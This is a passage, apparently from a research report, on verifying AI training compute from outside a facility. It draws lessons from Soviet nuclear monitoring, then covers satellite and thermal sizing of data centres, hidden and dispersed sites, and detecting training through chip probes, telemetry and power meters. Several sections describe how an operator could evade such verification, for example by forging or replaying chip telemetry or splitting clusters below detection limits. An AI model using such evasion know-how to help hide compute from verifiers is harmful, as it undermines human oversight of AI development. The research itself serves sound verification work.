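| Electricity supply | 1,000 MW (CIA estimate) | about 490 MW (calculated) |
| Capacity inferred at 2,400 kWh per SWU | 3.7 million SWU a year | 1.8 million SWU a year |
| Capacity according to Podvig | 0.9 million SWU a year | 6.2 million SWU a year |

The inferred capacity falls by half while the real capacity rises almost sevenfold, so the estimate goes from four times too high to about three and a half times too low. More accurate power readings would not have corrected either error.

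In 1993 the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry said that the country had more than twice as much highly enriched uranium as most people believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. The stock was more than 1,200 tonnes. The article does not attribute the underestimate to centrifuges, and "most people" may not include intelligence agencies with secret information. But Podvig calculates that centrifuges performed about 70 per cent of all Soviet separative work up to 1988, so an estimate based on electricity use that assumed diffusion would have been much too low.

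### Heat seen from orbit

A diffusion plant turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and a reactor making plutonium gives off heat from fission. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, studied whether satellites could use this heat to check that a state had closed such plants. They used declassified spy-satellite photographs to show that a camera with one-metre resolution could see vapour rising from large cooling towers. They also found that the infrared sensor on Landsat-5, a civilian satellite, could detect the warm roofs of large diffusion plants. Other researchers had already used the sensor to find warm water flowing from reactors into lakes and rivers.

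Bernstein examined the roofs more closely in Landsat-5 images of the Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio. Each pixel covered 120 metres by 120 metres, so a 13-hectare building filled only about nine pixels. In 1991 the whole plant was running. By 1994 the operators had shut down about 90 per cent of the stages in Building 326, while activity in Building 333 had changed little.

| Building | Roof temperature above surroundings, February 1991 | Roof temperature above surroundings, March 1994 |
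|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three buildings looked warmer in the 1994 image than in the 1991 one, including Building 326, which was mostly shut down by then. The 1991 image was taken on a windy day, and Bernstein calculates that a wind of 15 miles an hour could cool the roofs by about 15 °C. Sunshine could warm them by 10 to 15 °C. Building 326 became about 3 to 4 °C cooler relative to Building 333 between the two images, but the supplier's data processing might account for up to 2 °C of that. Bernstein concludes that infrared images can probably show whether a large diffusion plant is running, but these two were not enough to establish that Building 326 had mostly shut down.

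An operator could also change the roof's surface or insulation, or move heat to another part of the site. Bernstein would therefore use the images mainly to decide when and where to inspect. The images were no use for centrifuge plants, which would fill only one pixel on Landsat-5 and about four on Landsat-7. Bernstein took ten as the minimum for detection. Later satellites did not remove this limit for most sites. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a post about using Landsat-8 to observe a Chinese diffusion plant, noted that most nuclear facilities are not hot enough to stand out.

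Reactors are a better target because each fission releases about the same amount of energy, which ties a reactor's heat to the plutonium it makes. In a reactor that uses natural uranium and is run for weapons-grade plutonium, each megawatt of heat sustained for a day corresponds to roughly one gram of plutonium. A reactor producing 50 MW of heat for 300 days a year would make about 15 kg a year, nearly two significant quantities. The operator must release that heat somewhere, but can choose where.

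In 1945, Soviet planners were deciding where to build their first plutonium reactor. According to a letter that Bukharin quotes, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, warned that cooling towers would produce large amounts of steam and reveal the site. He recommended using a lake instead. The security chief's committee objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many similar lakes. Using a lake avoided the steam, but infrared satellites could later detect warm water flowing into lakes.

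A satellite measures the temperature of the water's surface, which depends on the reactor's power but also on how much water flows through the reactor, how the lake mixes, and the weather. It is therefore easier for an analyst to tell that a large reactor is operating than to estimate how much heat it produces.

Even an exact figure for a reactor's heat would not establish what it was producing. An operator can use the same reactor to make plutonium or tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The 1961 US estimate therefore gave production as "plutonium equivalent", counting 10 grams of tritium as one kilogram of plutonium. Some Soviet production reactors also supplied electricity and heating to nearby towns, so they had a civilian reason to run. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, considers satellites less useful for declared plants that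 are still operating, because an image may not show whether they serve military or civilian purposes.

### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

Plutonium made in a reactor cannot be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Zhang found that these plants have no evident heat signature in commercial satellite images, although their long buildings and tall chimneys may be recognisable. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, infers from periodic steam since January 2026 that a new reprocessing plant in China's Gansu province is probably operating, but the steam does not show how much plutonium the plant has separated.

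Krypton-85 is more closely related to a plant's plutonium output. It is a radioactive gas with a half-life of almost 11 years, and about 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 fissions produce it. Most of the gas stays trapped in the fuel until workers cut the fuel up and dissolve it in acid. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so it passes through ordinary filters and out of the chimney. An operator can capture it by cooling the exhaust gas until the krypton condenses, but this is expensive. An inspector downwind can collect air, separate the krypton and count its radioactive decays.

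The amounts of krypton and plutonium both depend on how many fissions took place in the fuel, but the ratio between them varies. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium undergoes fission, which leaves more krypton for each gram of plutonium. An inspector who assumed weapons-grade production when the plant was reprocessing ordinary power-station fuel would overestimate the plutonium.

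Distance also makes a plant's output harder to estimate. Kalinowski and colleagues (2004) studied air samples taken at several distances from a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany. Wind dilutes the krypton, and the plume may miss the sampler. Further away, the inspector also has to distinguish the plume from krypton that other plants have released over decades. A large commercial plant such as La Hague in France can release as much krypton in a few hours as a secret plant would while separating one significant quantity of weapons-grade plutonium.

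Schoeppner and Glaser (2016) modelled how this background would affect a worldwide search. They concluded that inspectors would have a realistic chance of detecting a secret plant only if it separated at least one significant quantity a week. A fixed network of stations looked too expensive, so they preferred mobile sampling at random locations. Inspectors could find smaller plants only if declared plants first released much less krypton, which would help more than a better detector.

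### Antineutrinos from reactors

Antineutrinos come even more directly from fission. The decaying fragments of split nuclei emit these nearly massless particles, about six for every fission. A reactor producing one gigawatt of heat emits around 2 × 10²⁰ a second. They pass through the reactor's walls and through the Earth, so no operator can block them.

Nearly all antineutrinos pass through a detector without interacting. The usual detector is a tank of liquid that gives off light when charged particles move through it. Occasionally an antineutrino hits the proton in a hydrogen nucleus and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of an electron. The positron produces a flash at once, and a second flash follows at least a few millionths of a second later, when another nucleus captures the neutron. The pair of flashes distinguishes the event from most background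 radiation. Neutron counters use timing in a similar way to identify neutrons from the same fission.

A tank holding one tonne of liquid, 25 metres from a power reactor producing 3 GW of heat, has about 4,000 such interactions a day, though it will not record them all. The number falls with the square of the distance, so at 25 km the same tank would have one or two a year. For a 50 MW reactor at that distance, even a thousand-tonne detector would have only about two dozen a year, and its operator would have to distinguish them from signals caused by cosmic rays, natural radioactivity and every other reactor in the region.

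Bernstein returned to remote monitoring in *Neutrino detectors as tools for nuclear security* (2020), a review written with several colleagues. They concluded that monitoring a known reactor from close by had become feasible. Detecting reactors further away might be possible in some cases after more research, but monitoring at very long range did not look feasible in the foreseeable future.

Close to a reactor, the antineutrino count is a good measure of the fission rate, but it also depends on the fuel. A plutonium-239 fission produces about a third fewer detectable antineutrinos than a uranium-235 fission, so the count falls by several per cent as plutonium builds up in the fuel, even at constant power. An inspector who sees the count fall needs separate information about either the power or the fuel to know which has changed. The antineutrinos' energies also shift slightly as the fuel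 changes, which could provide some of that information if the detector recorded enough of them.

### Signals that survive a change of technology

Reactor heat, krypton-85 and antineutrinos are useful for monitoring plutonium production because a reactor cannot make plutonium in quantity without fission. An engineer can change a reactor's design and cooling, but each fission will still release roughly the same energy and number of antineutrinos. These signals would not have revealed the Soviet centrifuges, because enrichment splits no atoms.

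No such constant fixes the amount of electricity needed per SWU. It depended on Soviet engineering, and Soviet engineers had good economic reasons to reduce it. The same is true of the electricity a chip needs per operation. Reeves's work shows that a verifier with patience and enough independent evidence may be able to reconstruct a large site's power supply from outside. To convert that power into operations, the verifier would need equally good evidence about the machines, and would have to renew it whenever the operator could have replaced them.

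## Can a data centre be found and sized from a distance?

An analyst who knows roughly where to look can usually find a large data centre in satellite images, and can use its cooling equipment to make a fair estimate of how much power it can draw. It is much harder to estimate how much energy the site used over a given period.

### Where the heat goes

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A data centre can't store much of that heat, so over an hour or more the heat leaving the site about equals the electricity used there. An outsider who could measure all the heat could therefore work out roughly how much electricity the site uses. A site that burns gas in its own turbines gives off more heat than the electricity it uses, because a simple turbine wastes over half of the fuel's energy as heat.

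A thermal satellite measures only the infrared radiation from surfaces, and most of a data centre's heat leaves in other ways. Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati company, has announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square metres. At full load it would release 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers. If the surroundings were at 27 °C and the site could lose this heat only by radiation, its surface would have to reach about 127 °C.

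Fans and water carry away most of a data centre's heat, so its roof stays far cooler than it would if it had to radiate all of it. A surface 10 °C warmer than its surroundings radiates about 60 watts per square metre more than they do, or 6 MW over ten hectares. If the data centre gives off 100 MW, the other 94 MW would leave in moving air or water vapour, and a satellite that measures surface temperature would mostly miss it.

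Two sites that use the same amount of electricity can look very different in the infrared, depending on how they are cooled. To remove 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C, fans have to move about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second. Evaporating about 40 litres of water a second removes the same amount of heat, and the wet surfaces may stay close to the temperature of the air.

Wind and sunshine can change a roof's temperature by as much as the computers inside do. At the Ohio enrichment plant that Bernstein studied, they changed it by as much as the plant's own heat did. Large pixels also weaken the signal. Landsat 8's thermal infrared pixels are 100 metres across, so a cooling yard of 500 square metres fills a twentieth of one pixel. If the yard is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, it raises the pixel's average temperature by only 1 °C.

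Construction also warms the ground. Researchers from Cambridge, Nanyang Technological University and elsewhere found that the land surface around AI data centres warms by 2 °C on average after they open, according to the Grenada Chronicle. Critics cited by Fortune (2026) replied that any building on empty or planted land would cause much of this warming. An analyst comparing images from before and after construction could therefore mistake warming caused by the building itself for heat from computing.

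### High-resolution thermal images

Smaller pixels let an analyst look at individual pieces of equipment. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Ten hectares fill about 8,000 pixels at that resolution, compared with ten on Landsat 8. SatVu says the heat from the chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site were active. The company presented the image as near-real-time, but it was probably taken in 2023, before the satellite failed, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

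The replacement satellite, HotSat-2, entered commercial service on 29 June 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). It has since photographed a data centre in Abilene, Texas. On its *SatVu* page, the data marketplace UP42 offers the satellite's images as "surface brightness temperature", the temperature at which a perfect radiator would give off the same infrared. Bare metal radiates poorly, so a metal roof can appear cooler than it is.

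SatVu promotes the images to investors as a way to tell when a site starts running. Neither the Rockdale release nor SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) converts temperatures into megawatts or compares them with meter readings. In an industrial use reported in August 2026, analysts combined HotSat-2 data with other sources to assess whether a production unit at a Texas gas-export terminal was running, and concluded that it was, according to SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026).

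Drones can get closer. In January 2026, SynMax, a company that sells energy data, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a data-centre campus in Red Oak, Texas. An industry database listed one 52 MW unit there as under construction, with a start date of 28 February, but the thermal images showed it running on 21 January. Such flights can help show when a site began operating, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre would be unlikely to let a foreign drone fly over it.

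To turn a thermal image into a power estimate, researchers would need many images of sites with metered power, taken in different weather and at different loads. They could then calculate how far the estimates differ from the metered values. SatVu's and SynMax's examples do not include this comparison.

### Sizing a site from its cooling equipment

The most detailed public estimates of power capacity rely mainly on ordinary photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts make them.

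Analysts begin with news reports, company announcements and existing databases. After reading that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

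They follow construction in free, low-resolution images. Then they buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, in which they can count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Specifications for hundreds of cooling products tell them how much heat a unit of a given type can remove, based on the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The estimate is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

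facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is like the ordinary overhead factor but compares power capacities instead of energy used. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by a standard industry conversion.

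Permits provide separate evidence. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators usually need an air-quality permit that states the number and size of their generators. The generators often have enough capacity to run the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres they increasingly don't.

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. It trusts this method more than the cooling estimate. Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, which is close to the manufacturer's rating for 12,500 eight-chip servers. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the same chips would need about 145 MW of IT power, and the whole facility would need about 174 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. Analysts therefore have to check what each power figure includes before comparing them.

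The estimates are strongest when several kinds of evidence agree. For the data centre in Abilene that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, based on direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. The analysts had adjusted the model using those reference values, so some of the agreement is to be expected. They now think 80 per cent of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

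Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model's estimate came out at 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

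### Two sites compared with their owners' statements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary satellite photographs could add to public statements about two data centres. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check of the database's method.

The first case was Khazna's site in Ajman. The company announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image taken the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and photographs from late May and June show foundation work still going on. The steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

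Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which the images also made implausible. By April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. However, the images could not be used to check the announced capacity of 100 MW, because the building was still unfinished.

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image and given their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation's author found a third substation about the same size as the 150 MW one and inferred a similar capacity. The utility separately announced that xAI had requested another 150 MW and that a substation was under construction to supply it. The inference was right, but it depended on the utility having provided the capacity of a similar substation.

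xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to generate power on site, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Campaigners had chartered an aeroplane to take the original photographs, though the author thinks a satellite could also have counted the turbines.

Photographs of the cooling equipment at Colossus gave a power estimate of about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The photographs could not show the chips, the speed of the cooling fans or the work the computers were doing. The author concludes that such images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and suggests further research on thermal images.

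### From capacity to energy used

A completed building may contain no working computers. In March 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described four of the site's eight buildings as complete and roofed, but not confirmed to be operating. It put the IT power then in use at 421 MW. By November, with more buildings running, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 824 MW.

Analysts judge whether a building is running by looking for small signs of activity. Some satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, reports such traces on one building's cooling towers in June 2025 and concludes that it was operating. In March 2026, images showed water vapour above that building but none above another, which still had a crane over it. In May, the second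 building had coloured traces on its fans and cars parked outside, and Epoch AI added 45 MW to its estimate of the campus's IT power.

Turning fans show that a building is removing heat, but not how much. To estimate Horinger's chip capacity, Epoch AI also used a reported rack occupancy of about 76 per cent, which a satellite image could not have shown.

Epoch AI estimates that even in full operation, its listed data centres typically use an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If it estimates a site's IT power capacity at 100 MW, and that estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true capacity is between 71 and 140 MW. At 60 to 80 per cent of that capacity, the site's computers draw 43 to 112 MW on average and use 93 to 242 GWh over 90 days. The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest, even before the analyst converts energy into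 operations.

That range assumes normal commercial use, but an operator could leave most of the computers idle or run them harder than usual. For a safer upper limit, the verifier could double the estimated capacity and assume continuous use, which gives 432 GWh. The verifier cannot set a comparable lower limit, because an image taken on one day does not show what happened on the other 89 days.

Electricity records, if the verifier can get them, could narrow the range because they measure energy over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the pattern to look for as a high load that changes little between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large refrigeration plants and some factories have a similar pattern. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

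Grid records also miss electricity generated on site. Epoch AI notes that Abilene uses both grid power and on-site natural gas. According to Cleanview, permits show that the site's gas turbines have an initial combined capacity of 360 MW. At 147 MW per building, the eight buildings would need almost 1,200 MW, so the turbines could supply about 30 per cent of the site's full load. A verifier would also need fuel records or meters on the turbines.

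### Small and concealed sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that large data centres can be found because the chillers that cool billions of dollars of equipment are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, makes a similar case for sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined peak rate of 10,000 H100s), which typically have a large footprint, a substation and a distinctive heat signature. The draft also considers it unlikely that buried transmission lines currently power any large data centre.

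The argument weakens quickly for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

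Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 MW as the approximate size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The figure comes from a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres smaller than 10 MW.

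If a program examined 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to check. According to the Federation of American Scientists paper, analysts probably can't reliably find even very large data centres from images alone unless they already know where to look. Epoch AI usually learns where to look from news reports or permits, which a secret site would not have.

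An operator can also hide a site deliberately, for example underground or beside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out a hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

Counting chips is another way to set an upper limit on hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit is very loose, since a million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW at Scher and Thiergart's figure for power per chip. A hidden site near that size would be among the largest data centres in the world.

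Open databases are also incomplete. Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and an estimated 46 per cent by 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The increase shows how much ordinary research can find. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret, since the database prioritises large sites and has only recently expanded outside the United States. But so much is missing that a site's absence from the database does not show that the site doesn't exist.

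### One training run at several sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined how a company might carry out a 10 GW training run without finding that much power in one place. It selected 23 existing gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The company would build a data centre beside each station and connect the data centres with 4,800 km of optical fibre.

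Each site would hold a copy of the model, as in the runs Rahman simulated, but the sites would combine their results after every batch of training data. Each batch would take about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so communication would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what the data centres would cost to build.

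Companies would still prefer a single campus if they could get enough power, because a network of sites adds engineering work, permits and points of failure. Epoch AI expects them to spread training runs across sites mainly above 10 GW.

Satellites could still detect the data centres if a run on this scale were dispersed, since a 300 MW site is 30 times the size at which detection becomes unreliable. But the size of a site would no longer indicate the size of the training run. An analyst who estimated every site correctly might still mistake the run for 23 separate medium-sized projects. To set an upper limit on the run's size, the verifier would have to add up the capacity of all the sites that could work together, or establish that no fast link connected them.

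Adding up capacities works only if the verifier has found all the sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. Each would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could hide clusters of that size and power them covertly, though not easily. Together the clusters would draw at least 120 MW, but each would draw less than the 10 MW at which the image classifier began to fail.

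## Do emissions show that the work is training?

A verifier who has found a data centre and estimated its energy use still has to work out whether the chips are training a model or serving one. In experiments, a sensor attached to a single chip identified the type of work about 97 per cent of the time. A meter on a whole building might also be able to identify it, but so far only simulations support that. Equipment that companies install to protect the electricity grid can also remove the signal the meter would need to detect.

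### How training and serving differ

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its share of the text, then the chips combine their results and adjust the parameters. No chip can begin the next step until the combined results arrive. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the chips as working in lockstep, all computing at nearly full power and then all exchanging data at close to idle power.

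A single chip's power draw also differs between the phases. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which draw a lot of power. The optimiser update reads and writes every parameter but does little arithmetic on each, so memory speed limits it and the chip draws less.

Serving needs only forward passes. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. Reading a new prompt takes a short burst of heavy computing, while generating the reply takes longer and draws less power. The chips serving one copy of a model have a rhythm, but it changes with the mix of requests, and different copies are not synchronized.

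This difference grows with the number of chips. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a drop of 560 W per chip. If each chip made the same swing at a random time, most of the swings would cancel. The fluctuation of unsynchronised chips grows only with the square root of their number, so the total would vary by roughly 0.1 MW instead of 28 MW. According to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), serving does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

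### Reinforcement learning looks partly like serving

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Producing the attempts takes only forward passes, the same computation the chips run when customers use the model.

When a developer trains a model on its own output, generating that output can take a large share of the computation. For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, generation makes up a quarter of the operations. If the developer discards three attempts out of four, generation makes up 8N of every 14N operations, or 57 per cent. Generation usually takes an even larger share of the time, because it uses the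 chips less efficiently.

Updates may also come minutes apart instead of every second or so, because a long attempt can take minutes. Some developers run generation and updates at the same time on separate groups of chips. A verifier who measured only the generating chips would conclude that they were serving a model, because they do the same kind of work, although here it is for training. A model's own attempts arguably contribute directly to updating it, so under Erben and colleagues' definition the verifier would have to count this work in the training total even though it looks like serving.

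The main detection experiments of 2026 used ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

### Recognising the work on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the cables that power an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The coil is a loop of wire that measures changes in a cable's current by picking up the changing magnetic field around it. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

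They ran 17 openly available language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Each model served text and also trained in three ways:

- full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters
- low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters
- gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each update

Ten runs of each gave 680 recordings. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI jobs, counting an idle chip as one.

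Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. A classifier used these numbers to label each job as AI training, AI serving or not AI. When tested on models that had not been used to fit it, it classified 97 per cent of recordings correctly. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training.

Most of the AI signal lay below about 20 kHz. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, so a much slower sensor might be good enough.

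The researchers had arranged the jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. If updates were less frequent, a five-second recording could miss them, and they are the clearest sign of training. All the recordings came from one chip. The probe does not respond to steady current, so it can help identify a job but cannot supply the energy reading a verifier would use to estimate the number of operations.

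*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a similar result from a far slower signal. Nvidia chips report their own power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, and software on the host computer can collect these figures without slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such figures once a second on nine models of chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, in 1,404 runs totalling about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier only had to decide whether a job was training, and it was right for 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows.

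The classifier worked on unfamiliar chips if it had been fitted on enough different ones. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate. Its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent when they fitted it on a single consumer chip.

Training on a token uses about three times as much energy as serving it, because the backward pass adds extra operations. That ratio is hard to avoid, but a verifier can apply it directly only if they know how many tokens a chip processed, which a power reading does not show.

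Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when there are many chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of non-training work as training. At a serving site with 10,000 chips, that would mean about 300 false alarms in every 30-second check. Checking again would remove some of them, but a serving job that resembles training in one check may well do so in later checks too.

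Harack and colleagues judged that power data could not yet reliably identify the work being done. The 2026 experiments have largely overturned that judgement for ordinary jobs on chips that a verifier can reach.

### Why the verifier would want its own probe

Telemetry costs almost nothing to collect because the chips already produce it, but the operator controls the software that reads and reports it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. An operator could also replay old readings from a permitted job.

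Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings. The verifier would need to read the counters through a channel the operator cannot alter, with a signature to prove where the data came from and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Current chips do not offer this. According to Monfared and colleagues, even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its use.

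The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would belong to the verifier. It measures the current that powers the chip, so the operator cannot change the reading by editing a file. The operator would have to change what the chip does, which tends to slow the training.

The verifier still has to protect the probe, much as the IAEA protects its own instruments with seals and cameras. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A few trusted meters might also help check telemetry from many chips. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's reported power with readings from a smart plug across 49 workloads.

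Monfared and colleagues suggest a different approach for cases where neither the chip nor its host can be trusted. The verifier sends the chip a calculation and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. This is no longer passive measurement. It also shows how busy the chip is more than what it is working on.

### Looking for a rhythm at the building's meter

Probing every chip in a large data centre would take tens of thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one meter for a rack or a whole building could detect training instead. They assume such a meter would take about ten readings a second, a millionth of the rate of the probe on the H200.

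At that speed a meter cannot separate the passes within a training step, but it can record the alternation between computing and communicating, which repeats about once a second. The timing varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested link can slow a run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. An analyst who splits the power readings into frequencies may therefore not find the sharp peak that a perfectly regular rhythm would produce.

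Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method for following a drifting tone from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. It has three steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

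The score is:

score = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chosen frequency's strength and the median strength in that frame, and one frequency step is 0.0625 Hz. A rhythm ten times as strong as the median adds 2.3 to the sum in each frame. Following it still raises the sum if it moves by one step per frame, which subtracts 1. Random fluctuations also produce a best path, but with a lower score. In one simulated serving trace, the score was 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

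Kimpson and colleagues had no power recordings from a real AI data centre, so they simulated some. In the permitted case, one large serving job accounted for 90 per cent of the computers' peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the other case, a large training run replaced the serving job. They generated 200 power traces of each kind and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the permitted traces triggered a false alarm.

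The tracker detected every large training run when the rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96 per cent when it wandered the most of any condition tested. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent when the rhythm wandered by 0.1 Hz.

The meter also has to be fast enough:

| Readings per second | Averaging time for each reading | Training runs detected |
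|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Many existing meters average their readings over a full second, which blends the high and low parts of a one-second cycle into a single value. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power supplies in Meta's racks average over one second and that the company logs a value only every few seconds.

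Grid data are recorded much less often. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* presents half-hourly readings from 96 British data-centre sites as evidence of, among other things, rising electricity use during training runs. If each training step takes one second, a reading covers about 1,800 steps, so the readings cannot show the rhythm of the steps. A rise in use could equally come from new customers or newly installed chips.

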